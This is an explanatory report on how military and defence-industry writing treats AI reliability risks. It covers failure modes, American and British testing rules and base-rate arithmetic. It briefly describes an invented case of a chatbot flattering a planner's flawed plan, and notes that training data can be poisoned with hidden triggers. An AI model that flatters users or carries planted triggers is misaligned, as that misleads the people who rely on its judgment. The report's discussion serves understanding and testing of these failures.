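# What Military and Defence-Industry Writing Shows About Perceived AI Reliability Risks

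## AI failures in military systems and the published writing about them

Armed forces use artificial intelligence mainly to sort information and suggest how to act on it. Software picks vehicles out of drone video, predicts when an engine part will wear out, drafts intelligence summaries and ranks possible targets for a commander, who can accept or reject the suggestion. Some of it also steers drones, boats and munitions. The Maven Smart System, a well-known American example, searches imagery and other data for targets. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reportedly relied heavily on Maven in the 2026 war with Iran. Ukraine's Delta system pools data from the country's sensors.

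Most military AI systems learn from examples. For instance, engineers give a program thousands of labelled pictures of tanks, and it learns which features go with the label. Because nobody writes the rule down, it can't be read to find out where it will go wrong. Militaries, their laboratories and their suppliers have published a great deal about the resulting failures, and outside analysts read that writing for signs of what each military fears. Interpreting it well requires knowing something about the failures, and about who wrote each text and why.

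### How these systems fail

In this literature, reliability is how consistently a system does its job under stated conditions. Robustness is how well it performs when conditions change or an enemy interferes. A brittle system is one whose performance drops sharply when its inputs differ from those its makers prepared it for. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of a target recogniser that excels in clear weather and fails in fog. Such a system may be reliable in a desert summer, so a buyer who tests it only there will not discover its brittleness.

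The fog case is an example of **distribution shift**, a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, warns that a model with no training data from below-freezing weather will be inaccurate in the cold. The shift can also develop gradually, as dirt builds up on a sensor. It is dangerous because models cannot dependably recognise unfamiliar data, so they keep producing answers. In DefenseScoop's *Why Centcom wants ‘self-service’ computer vision for warfighters*, Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, described an enemy who has switched to a white van when the model is very good at finding a red Toyota.

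An **adversarial input** is one designed to make a model err. In August 2023 a satellite photographed a Russian Tu-95 bomber at Engels-2 air base with car tyres laid across its wings and fuselage. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* reports that Moore later confirmed the tyres were meant to confuse incoming weapons that use image matching. Her colleague Michael Foster, the command's chief data officer, told DefenseScoop that the tyres were presumably there to defeat AI that detects bomber shapes. The two accounts differ slightly, and an image-matching seeker need not contain a learned model, so the tyres illustrate the tactic well but are weaker evidence of an AI failure.

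An enemy can also tamper with the training data, planting examples that make the model fail when a hidden trigger appears but work normally otherwise. The National Academies consider testing for every possible trigger intractable. They also found that much published research on attacks assumes unrestricted access to the model, which an enemy is unlikely to get on a well-defended Air Force system. Camouflage needs no such access, which is one reason to take it more seriously than the more sophisticated laboratory attacks.

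**Opacity** is the difficulty of finding out why a model gave a particular output, and explainability is the degree to which people can find out. Suppose software tells a commander that one of two similar buildings is a headquarters. If it cannot show the basis for that judgment, she cannot know whether it rests on radio traffic or a coincidence of roof shape. In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) add that engineers struggle to diagnose the failure when an opaque system fails. Several of the paper's contributors work in the Pentagon's chief AI office.

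**Automation bias** is a user's failure to check a machine's output enough before accepting it. It includes acting on a wrong recommendation and failing to act because no alarm sounded. Kahn and colleagues measured the first kind by asking 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to classify aircraft as friendly or hostile. The cadets then saw advice, supposedly from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The comparison group was 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. In the easier rounds, where looking carefully could be enough to identify the aircraft, cadets followed wrong advice from the algorithm in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group did so in 9%. The denominators include trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the rates estimated from the statistical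 model are about 8% and 18%.

So the cadets did better, but they were students at a screen with no lives at stake. People in both groups made the opposite error far more often, keeping a wrong answer despite correct advice in about 45% of trials. The experiment cannot distinguish distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer. The same error has killed people in combat. Kahn and colleagues write that when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew rejected the identification. They also cite earlier research showing that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with an erratic one, which creates a difficulty for designers.

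**Hallucination** is plausible but false output from a generative model, the sort of program behind chatbots. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN story, describes a report that circulated across the US military in spring 2026, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. A special operations analyst had prepared the report with help from a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Military planes were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board before officials looked harder at the report, according to the passage of the CNN story in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). The account rests on anonymous sources. If it is right, many people passed on a single false claim, probably partly because of automation bias.

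**Sycophancy** is a model's tendency to give users the answers they appear to want. Public military cases are hard to find, so the example here is invented. A planner tells a chatbot that a plan is his best work and asks for an assessment, and the chatbot praises a supply route that a colleague would have questioned. The output may contain no false statement, which makes the fault harder to spot than a hallucination.

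The last failure mode is **unexpected interaction between linked systems**, in which the parts work as intended individually but fail in combination. The National Academies give the example of a sensor software update. The update may improve the sensor, but the recogniser that reads its pictures now receives data unlike any it learned from. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds that when several AI agents work together, communication between them can fail and the group can behave in ways no single agent would. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI in conventional sensors and intelligence tools, even outside the nuclear command system, could give leaders false confidence in the information behind a nuclear decision.

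Real accidents rarely fit under just one of these headings. In June 2025 the US Navy cut short a test after an uncrewed vessel capsized a support boat, and the AI Incident Database lists both the onboard controls and the autonomous command software as allegedly implicated. The cause could equally have been a bad interaction between the two or a fault in either one.

### Why an accurate detector can be mostly wrong

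One further problem needs no malfunction at all. Take a detector that is right 95% of the time, both on targets and on everything else, and let it scan 10,000 objects of which 100 are targets. It finds 95 of the targets and misses 5. Of the 9,900 other objects it wrongly flags 5%, which is 495. The operator therefore receives 590 alerts, and the share that are correct is

95 ÷ (95 + 495) = 95 ÷ 590 ≈ 16%.

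About five alerts in six are false, even though the detector achieved its stated accuracy by classifying 9,500 of the 10,000 objects correctly. This happens because only 100 of the objects are targets. If half had been targets, 95% of the alerts would have been correct. With only 10 targets, fewer than 2% would have been. Overall accuracy is a poor guide when targets are rare, since a detector that never raised an alert would have classified 9,900 objects correctly.

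Recall is the share of real targets that a detector finds, here 95%, and precision is the share of its alerts that are correct, here 16%. A designer can usually increase one by accepting less of the other. The National Academies note that a system for aiming weapons may need high precision even if that lowers recall, while a surveillance mission may need the reverse. If recall stayed at 95%, the detector in the example would have to wrongly flag fewer than 1% of non-targets, instead of 5%, for even half of its alerts to be correct.

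A supplier who tests a target detector on images that are half tanks and half empty fields can truthfully report 95% precision, but the buyer will get much lower precision over open country, where tanks are rare. An operator who has cleared several hundred false alarms may also start to dismiss the true ones. A text that gives an accuracy figure without saying how common the targets were omits the number a commander most needs.

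### Who writes about these failures

The several forms of public writing differ in who takes responsibility for them. The table describes the usual arrangement, but practice varies by country.

| Kind of text | Who writes it | For whom | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding directive | Policy staff in a defence ministry | Commanders and programme managers | The minister or a senior deputy |
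| Testing manual | Engineers and analysts in test offices | Testers and contractors | The head of the test office |
| Engineering journal | Engineers at military institutes, arms firms and universities | Other engineers | Editors and referees, often a security reviewer too |
| Staff-college journal | Serving officers and instructors | Other officers | Editors, sometimes the author's superiors |
| Official newspaper | Staff journalists, officers and military academics | The ranks and the public | The ministry or party body that runs it |
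| Purchase notice | Programme and contracting staff | Companies that might bid | The contracting authority |

A directive carries the most authority. The Pentagon's policy office issued Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, in January 2023, and officials must follow it whatever they privately think of AI. A testing manual contains the procedures for carrying out such orders, and its detail is often more revealing because someone had to decide which failures were worth the money to look for.

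Articles are less authoritative and contain more opinion. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) examines 59 Chinese-language articles from 2020 to 2022 on obstacles to military AI. Affiliates of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), wrote 20 of them. Staff of defence companies and research organisations wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12. The other 11 gave no affiliation or came from elsewhere. More than three-quarters appeared in journals, including engineering journals, managed by the PLA, the defence industry or another arm of the state.

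American authors also go through review before publication. The front page of the paper by Kapusta and colleagues shows that the Pentagon's Office of Prepublication and Security Review cleared it on 11 March 2025, and that MITRE, the research organisation that employs one of them, gave it a separate release number. Former officials' work is reviewed too. *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026), a paper on computer vision, is by a former director for analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets satellite imagery for the US government. It came out in August 2026, but its information stops at 7 January because of the time review took. It carries the standard disclaimer that the views are the author's alone, which is worth taking literally.

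In a purchase notice for a project named Desert Sentry, Central Command asked companies for tools that would let ordinary analysts build a working image-recognition model in seven days or less. DefenseScoop quotes Moore as explaining that throwing tyres on a bomber takes far less time than training a model to recognise the bomber despite them. The notice clearly reflects a worry that models go out of date faster than specialists can retrain them.

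### From a text to what a military does

Suppose an engineer at a military institute writes that target recognisers fail against camouflage. A reader who concludes that the engineer's country will hold back weapons that use them is making three assumptions, any of which could be false on its own: that the engineer believes what he wrote, that the institution shares his belief, and that the institution acts on it.

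Secrecy is the most common obstacle to inferring what an author believes. An author may never have seen the best systems, or may have seen them but lack permission to discuss them. Bresnick gives both warnings about PLA-affiliated authors. Review before publication probably also skews the record toward well-known faults, because reviewers remove specifics, such as which sensor fails in which weather, and leave what any engineer could have compiled from open research.

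Censorship removes articles before an analyst can count them, and self-censorship changes the content of those that remain. Open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, so Bresnick treats a recommendation ("China should develop better sensors") as evidence of a perceived weakness. That seems a sensible way to read guarded prose, but it will also misread some recommendations written to win grants, since research papers everywhere tend to end by recommending more research.

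Writers with something to promote have the opposite incentive, to overstate a problem. Kapusta and colleagues describe AI as brittle and opaque, complain that separate test teams miss faults that cross the boundaries between them, and then offer a framework that addresses these problems. There is little reason to doubt their sincerity, because the National Academies committee had described much the same technical weaknesses two years earlier and had no framework to promote. Readers have more reason to be suspicious when a company writes about camouflage and sells radar that can see through it.

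A ministry that publishes its rules in English knows that allies and rivals will study them, and may write partly to reassure or deter those readers. Bresnick thinks deliberate misrepresentation is unlikely in the articles he studied, because they are in Chinese and address other Chinese defence experts. That is a fair presumption for a technical paper on sensors, but a weaker one for an official newspaper, whose editors can expect foreign analysts to read every issue.

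Even a sincere author may be expressing only a personal view. Bresnick declines to say how much influence the authors he studies have inside the PLA, and more analysts should show the same restraint. Senior officers may not speak for their government either. AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) describes top uniformed leaders urging caution while the administration above them pressed for faster adoption. If authors at unconnected institutes raise the same worry for years, it is less likely to be one person's preoccupation. But where a single authority runs most of the journals, repetition may reflect what editors like to print. A directive is by definition the institution's stated position, though it may be a compromise that none of its drafters fully believes.

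Institutions' conduct is even further from their written views. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released a strategy to speed up military AI and promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, summarising CNN, reports that officials said different parts of the government use different AI tools under different orders and safety standards. An institution can thus hold a cautious view on paper while many of its offices act differently. Standing procedures may also create this gap. Kahn and colleagues point out that if these procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is responsible for the resulting errors, however well it has trained the operator.

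Accounts of how people handled an AI error also need checking. The Jerusalem Post says the special operations analyst discovered that AI had generated the report on the Chinese ship. In the CNN wording that Slashdot quotes, the analyst wrote the report and other officials caught the mistake. A reader who saw only the Jerusalem Post's retelling would wrongly conclude that the analyst's own check had worked, when in CNN's account that check was missing.

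Purchase notices come closest to showing what governments do, because a government that asks for bids has at least begun to act. It may still fund nothing. Foster said of Desert Sentry that Central Command might fund several pilot projects, one, or none.

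## American directives and testing manuals

Besides directives and manuals, the Pentagon publishes guidebooks on testing AI that are only advisory. Together, these documents show which failures American officials thought likely enough to plan for. A few passages also show that officials knew of a failure but had no settled way to test for it.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, replaced a 2012 version. It was still the latest version in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the defense secretary until 3 September to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions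 Don’t Need an Overhaul* urged officials to use it to tighten the definitions. No new version appears to have been made public by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

The standing of the testing documents is less certain. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) took effect on 9 December 2024, and two guidebooks followed in 2025. Under the memorandum, the department must bring all its relevant policies into line, and intelligence and defence officials had 120 days to submit standard testing methods for review. The manual and guidebooks may therefore be due for replacement, even if nobody has cancelled them.

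### The directive on autonomous weapons

The directive covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has chosen. Its main concern is "unintended engagement", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to hit. It defines failure broadly, as any loss of intended function, and lists causes. Some are internal, such as human error, faulty interaction between operator and machine, malfunctions and coding mistakes. About half are enemy actions: cyberattacks, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, spoofing, decoys and other countermeasures. The last cause listed is "unanticipated situations on the battlefield".

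Nothing on that list is specific to machine learning. Distribution shift would have to come under unanticipated situations, and automation bias under faulty interaction. The rules on modified weapons are more revealing, because they require a new review of an approved weapon if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. All of these except the algorithms are possible sources of distribution shift, so the drafters evidently understood the problem, whatever they called it.

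The testing chapter applies regardless of how the Pentagon buys the weapon. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour, check the software against cyberattack, and confirm that the algorithms "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data". The reprogramming rule makes sense only if officials expect some models to go wrong in the field and need quick repair, the same worry that lay behind Central Command's Desert Sentry notice. After the first operational tests, any change to the system needs further testing to make sure it has not weakened critical safety features.

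The directive makes this testing mandatory by stating that systems "will" go through it, but its standards leave more room for interpretation. Testing has to be "realistic", confidence "sufficient" and human judgment "appropriate", and the directive sets no maximum failure rate. It assigns an under secretary to oversee minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Its glossary adds that minimising failure means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission, and does not mean "never engaging targets". The Pentagon clearly fears wrongful strikes, but the directive does not commit it to accepting any particular delay or loss of effectiveness to prevent them.

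Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. The exemptions are semi-autonomous weapons, supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking incoming objects, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The deputy secretary can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause doesn't mention the testing chapter, so on paper urgent weapons must still be tested.

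Officials sometimes describe these rules as stricter than they are. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive does not require this, and much of it explains how to approve weapons that strike without further human action.

*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, makes a different criticism of the directive. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that people still apply its definition to the drone or munition, while the software that fuses sensor feeds and assigns targets is taking over the choice of what to strike. They want the definition to include any software agent that can select and engage targets. The current text partly covers such software, because a semi-autonomous weapon can be one that suggests or ranks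 targets. But the directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so a stand-alone targeting program such as Maven probably falls outside it.

### The manual, the guidebooks and the assurance paper

The Department of Defense manual applies more widely, to AI in almost anything the Pentagon acquires, including software that only gives advice. It covers operational testing, in which evaluators judge how well a system works in realistic military use, and live-fire testing, which examines how well a system survives attack and how lethal it is. Its vocabulary comes from machine learning and includes data poisoning, evasion (the use of adversarial inputs), drift in a model's data or performance, and emergent behaviour that nobody programmed. It also requires testers to allow for variation between models trained on the same data, and for changes that arise when engineers compress a model to fit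 a smaller computer.

The terminology was still somewhat unsettled. The manual lists "extraction" among the attacks to include in live-fire tests, and security researchers use the word for stealing a model or its training data. The glossary instead defines it as using AI techniques to retrieve information from data, which is not an attack, so a tester who followed that definition would test for the wrong thing.

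The manual's demands vary a good deal in force, depending on the verb.

| Verb | What the manual attaches to it |
|---|---|
| must | Live-fire tests include poisoned data and attempts to deceive the model; test plans account for hallucinations; testers make timely detection of drift possible |
| will | One test dataset stays hidden from the developers and includes unfamiliar examples |
| should | Training, validation and test data represent real operations |
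| may | Testers examine the model on its own, including under attack |

"Must" and "will" impose duties, "should" recommends and "may" permits. Tests of the model itself are, a little surprisingly, in the bottom row, probably because operational testers care about the whole system. The manual does require them to test the model as part of that system, but a team that skips the separate test will find it harder to trace a later failure to its source. The director of operational testing can approve exceptions, even to duties, for programmes on the office's oversight list.

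The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, until procedures for testing them mature. Yet it requires test plans to account for hallucinations, which it defines as a fault in generated content. Its drafters probably recognised the problem before they had a method for it, so an exclusion like this one is poor evidence that a military is unconcerned.

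The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) is for testers who look for faults while engineers are still building a system. It says that traditional comprehensive testing is "no longer feasible" for many AI components. Their outputs are unpredictable and can change with small changes in the input. Some models are opaque, with too many parameters to explore and behaviour that depends in complicated ways on the training data. As a result, testers cannot safely generalise from the tests they have run to situations they have not tested. The guidebook gives no such warning about older AI that follows rules written by people, which it calls "just software". The office in charge of this kind of testing published the assessment, and it has little to gain from declaring its usual methods inadequate, though doing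 so might support a request for a larger budget.

It advises testers to join a project early, prove mathematically what a program will or won't do where they can, and insist on testable requirements, such as "finds nine trucks in ten at two kilometres in fog" rather than "recognises vehicles reliably".

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, published in September 2025, covers machines that act physically without continuous human control. It states that it "is not a directive". It argues that removing the operator moves responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester. It also warns that opaque components perform in unknown ways in untested scenarios, that requirements are often vague or untestable, and that measures of how well people and autonomous machines work together are immature.

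One of the methods it recommends is the assurance case, a structured argument that a system is fit for a stated use. The 2025 framework by Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, a non-binding research paper, is also built on claims. A team using this approach might begin with the claim that a drone will not strike outside its assigned area. It would divide that into smaller claims, for example that the drone can determine its position and that it stops when it cannot, and then attach test results to each. This makes a claim without evidence easy to spot, even when separate teams tested the parts. The weakness is that the team chooses the claims, so the argument leaves out any failure that nobody imagined.

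None of these documents explains how to test a chatbot like the one behind the false report about the Chinese ship. The directive covers weapons, the manual excludes generative AI, the February guidebook leaves it to later editions, and the September guidebook omits decision aids that do not physically act. Other Pentagon guidance may cover such chatbots, but in these documents the formal procedures are strongest for image-recognition systems and weakest for the tools staff officers adopted most recently.

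The White House memorandum does cover such tools. It accuses earlier administrations of "undue bureaucracy" but still orders that all AI in national security be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, so reliability remained a requirement after a change of government that altered much else. It also raises the risk, barely mentioned in the older documents, that a supplier might disable, degrade or alter a system the military depends on. The background is probably the dispute described in Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Early in 2026 the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop contractual safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

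### Testing one system, step by step

A hypothetical drone flies to an area an operator has marked, finds armoured vehicles there with a learned image recogniser, and attacks them without further approval. It is an autonomous weapon and fits none of the exemptions.

The Department of Defense directive requires three senior officials to check the drone's design and the plans for it before formal development. They verify that commanders can exercise judgment over its use, and that it will break off or ask for instructions if it cannot finish within the intended time and area. They also need a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

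The Department of Defense manual requires the programme manager to ensure that the test team receives the developer's datasets and trained models, which suggests that its drafters expected suppliers to withhold them. The manual distinguishes four sets of data. Developers train the model on a training set and adjust its settings with a validation set drawn from the same population. They share a test set with the government's testers so that both measure the same thing. The testers also keep an independent test set, which has no examples in common with the others, and hide it from developers because a developer who had seen it could tune a model to pass. For a drone, this set might include snow, smoke, burnt-out tanks and plywood decoys.

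The testers then measure the recogniser's accuracy, precision and recall. The manual has no explicit rule for how common tanks should be in the test pictures, though a dataset that represented operations accurately would have the right proportion. Testers may also repeat the training to see how much the resulting models differ.

In the next stage, which is mandatory, testers run the model on the drone's own processor with the real camera, radio and flight software. They look for faults that appear only when these parts run together, and they work out what each kind of error would lead to. A single accuracy score does not distinguish between missing a tank, which wastes a sortie, and classifying a school bus as a tank, which is a catastrophe.

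The test team also assesses whether operators can predict what the drone will do, notice when it has left its normal limits, and react in time. The manual never uses the term "automation bias", and it tells testers to evaluate the "existence of confidence" between user and system, a test that a user with too much confidence would pass. The February guidebook sets a better target, "calibrated trust", which means trust that matches how good the system is.

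The testers then attack the system as an enemy would, by poisoning data, trying to fool the recogniser and probing the model for information. They use simulation for conditions too rare or dangerous to stage. They also have to show that engineers can retrain the drone quickly, for instance by giving the engineers pictures of a new kind of camouflage and timing how long they take. Before the drone is fielded, a second group of three officials reviews the test results, the training, the final legal review and the arrangements for monitoring.

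After units receive the drone, testers must still support monitoring, such as automatic alerts and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. The programme manager must decide in advance what will trigger new tests. One trigger should be camera pictures that stop resembling the training data when winter comes. If commanders want to use the drone against supply trucks as well as tanks, the change may be large enough to send the drone back to the senior officials.

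### Why a clean test record can mislead

Suppose the commanders of this drone will accept a wrongful strike in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attacks. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no wrongful strike in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual standard of 95% confidence requires enough trials for that chance to be no more than 5% when p is 1 in 1,000:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

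Under the 3/n rule, after n trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The rule works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Three thousand trials without a failure support a limit of 1 in 1,000. Thirty trials support a limit of only about 1 in 10, and even 30 is a generous number of firings for an expensive missile. If the test plan allows one failure, it takes around 4,700 trials to support the 1-in-1,000 limit.

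Those numbers are demanding but not impossible for a cheap drone or a simulator. The greater difficulty is that the result holds only if the trials resemble real use. Say the drone strikes wrongly once in 10,000 attacks in clear weather and once in 10 in fog. A team that runs all 2,995 trials in clear weather has about a 74% chance of seeing no failure at all and reporting a rate below 1 in 1,000. If a fifth of real attacks take place in fog, the actual rate is

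(0.8 × 0.0001) + (0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 0.02,

or 1 in 50, twenty times the limit. The arithmetic of the test was correct throughout.

Testing separately in every combination of four kinds of weather, three kinds of terrain, and day or night would mean testing 24 conditions, and a separate guarantee for each would take about 72,000 trials. Those trials would still cover only conditions that somebody thought of. Simulation makes large numbers of trials practical, and the manual relies on it, but a simulator that doesn't model fog can't reveal failures caused by fog. The trials must also be independent, and 3,000 video frames from one flight are closer to one trial than to 3,000.

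The formula assumes that failures occur by chance at a fixed rate, and an enemy undermines that assumption more than the weather does. An opponent who finds one picture that fools the recogniser will present it every time, and a weakness that affects one input in a million can then make every attack fail. Random trials are unlikely to reveal such a weakness, so the adversarial tests the manual calls for are more useful than a larger sample. But passing them shows only that one team found no weakness in the time it had.

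Douglas Schmidt, who approved the 2024 manual as head of operational testing, argues that the military can now field software faster than anyone can assess it. For example, a team that can run 20 trials a day needs 150 days to complete 3,000. If the developer retrains the recogniser every two weeks, each version is strictly speaking a different system, and the team can run only 280 trials on it. Under the 3/n rule, 280 trials can show at best that the failure rate is below about 1%.

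An update such as a radio repair leaves most of the evidence about the recogniser valid, and the Department of Defense manual instructs testers to automate as much as they can and to use all relevant earlier data. Earlier data is harder to reuse after retraining, which can change the model's behaviour anywhere. The manual requires testing to "keep pace" with development but doesn't explain what should happen when it can't. Development is unlikely to slow down. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software" took effect on 8 September. The June memorandum likewise calls for both rigorous testing and making the most advanced commercial models available to national security staff "without delay", but it gives no rule for choosing between speed and testing.

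### Whether programmes follow the rules

In October 2023, nine months after the revised directive took effect, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that the Pentagon would say little about the reviews the directive requires. The directive does not oblige the Pentagon to publish their outcomes. Without a count of the weapons that officials approved, refused or excused by waiver, outsiders cannot tell whether the reviews are demanding or a formality.

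It is also unclear whether the offices given duties under the published rules have enough staff to perform them, and the Pentagon has since cut the office that issued the manual. Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked the Pentagon in a June 2026 letter whether its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had dedicated people to analyse civilian harm while it develops, tests and fields weapons.

The documents also cannot show how often a failure occurs. Officials may list hallucination or data poisoning because they have seen it happen, because they read about it in civilian research, or because leaving it out would look careless. A requirement that costs money is better evidence of concern than an entry in a glossary. Building a separate dataset that developers never see is expensive, and so is keeping engineers ready to retrain a weapon's model in the middle of a campaign. Both requirements suggest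 that officials expect models to face conditions in war that were missing from their training data.

Congress may turn some of this into law. Arms Control Today reports that a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026. A statute would bind the Pentagon's leaders, who can now rewrite the directive themselves.

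## Official guidance in Britain, the European Union and Asia

Britain sorts military AI systems by the risk of each use, while the American directive on autonomous weapons sorts systems by what they do. Under the American directive, a weapon that can choose and strike its own targets usually goes to senior officials for review, and software that only advises does not. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, covers target recognition in surveillance video, planning aids for commanders and language models that handle personnel matters. It also covers reinforcement learning, which the Pentagon's testing manual excludes along with generative AI.

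### What Britain requires of a system

JSP 936 divides reliability into three qualities. A reliable system produces the intended outcome within acceptable limits, even if nobody can predict each output. A robust system responds appropriately to inputs outside its intended design. A secure system protects its data against accident and attack, and doesn't create weaknesses in the systems it connects to. The definition of robustness is modest, because a recognition system that could no longer identify anything in fog would still count as robust if it reported the problem. That is probably the right standard, since the ministry accepts that developers are unlikely to foresee every unfamiliar input.

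Most of the duties refer to an "operational design domain", the conditions in which a system is designed to work. Suppose the navy buys software that finds mines in sonar pictures, and its domain is sandy seabed in the North Sea. The team must set performance targets for that domain and show that the software meets them, including at the edges, where sand gives way to gravel. It must also show that the software behaves safely outside the domain, such as over rock, perhaps by handing the pictures back to the crew, and it must limit the software's behaviour, such as where or when it can operate. Once the software is in service, someone must monitor both its performance and the seabed where it is used. If engineers retrain it, they must test its old abilities as well as the new ones, because a model that learns to find a new kind of mine can lose its ability to find an old one.

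These duties are compulsory, and together they amount to a plan for distribution shift. An inspector could check them by asking for the results. But the amount of testing required depends on how the domain is worded. A team that writes "seabed" must do far more testing than one that writes "sandy seabed in summer", and JSP 936 does not prevent a team from choosing the narrower wording to save work.

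*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) criticises the American directive and Britain's 2024 guidance for not specifying how their principles apply to weapons that adapt. If the British guidance in question is JSP 936, the criticism is partly right. The ministry requires retesting after retraining and recommends planning for systems that learn in the field, but it leaves the method to each project. The paper also attributes "red-line prohibitions" to the British guidance, but JSP 936 has no list of forbidden systems. The ministry explains there that no such list is possible because whether a system is acceptable depends on how it works.

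The data rules also have a gap, because they require developers and verifiers to use separate datasets but only recommend collecting the verifiers' data separately. If the navy recorded all its sonar pictures in one August exercise and then divided them up, it would meet the requirement with no winter pictures in any set. Only the duty to test across the whole domain would expose the omission, and only if the domain included winter.

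Britain asks for more information on base rates than the Pentagon does. A system's requirements must state the distribution of its training and test data, so a buyer should be able to find out how common mines were in the test. However, JSP 936 also suggests over-representing rare classes to help a model learn to recognise them. That is good advice for training, but over-representing rare classes in a verification set would inflate measured precision, and the ministry does not clearly limit the advice to training.

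JSP 936 contains no pass marks. The evidence has to match the reliance that users place on the system, and the people who own the risk decide whether it does. Where AI replaces an existing method, the ministry suggests that "globally at least equivalent" performance may be a suitable target. Take analysts who identify 90% of vehicles correctly by day and by night, and a program that manages 98% by day and 70% by night. If three-quarters of the pictures are daytime ones, the program's overall score is

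(0.75 × 98%) + (0.25 × 70%) = 91%.

It passes overall even though it performs much worse than the analysts do at night. An overall comparison can hide this brittleness, so a careful team would apply the standard to each condition separately.

The ministry concedes that explaining an individual decision can be impossible, and argues that a system's performance is what matters, which makes testing critical. The Pentagon's February 2025 guidebook says comprehensive testing of many AI components is no longer feasible. If both are right, some systems can be neither explained nor fully tested. For such systems, JSP 936 says the project must not use AI if the difficulty of assurance leaves too much risk.

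The ministry's most useful rule for chatbots requires a label on any document or image made with the help of AI. The ministry expects language models to produce "credibly incorrect outputs" that mislead people into poor decisions. Office assistants are exempt where the risk from their output is low, but an intelligence report on a ship's cargo would be unlikely to qualify. A label on the American report about the Chinese ship would not have corrected its account of the cargo, but later readers would have known what to check. The ministry followed the labelling rule in JSP 936, where a note under the foreword discloses that AI helped to write it.

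### Who accepts the risk in Britain

Each of the ministry's main organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO). When a system passes from its developers to its users, the officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk of using it. Every use also gets a risk rating. An organisation can approve a minor or moderate risk itself. A major risk needs defence-wide oversight, for example by the committee that approves investments. A critical risk goes to the second permanent under secretary (a very senior civil servant) or, exceptionally, to a minister.

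The rating depends on residual risk, the risk that would remain if every safeguard worked as intended. A team that is optimistic about its safeguards will therefore get a lower rating and a less senior approver. One of the easiest safeguards to write down is "The operator will check the output", and the West Point experiment on automation bias gives some reason to doubt it.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises how its Responsible AI Senior Officers (RAISOs) think the work is going. Seventeen organisations have appointed one, from the Army to the Oil and Pipeline Agency. The ministry describes its progress as "at a formative stage". Across all the officers' statements, the most significant problem was a shortage of qualified and experienced staff. Guidance on applying the policy to particular uses was unfinished, and some organisations could not yet judge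 what suppliers offered them. RAISOs do not develop, test or certify systems themselves, so when they accept a risk they rely on the specialists the ministry is short of.

In this document, officers report on their own organisations, and the tone is mostly positive. It gives no figures for how many systems are in use, how many failed their tests or how many projects were stopped. The admissions about staff are more believable than the rest because every organisation made them and they don't fit the positive tone.

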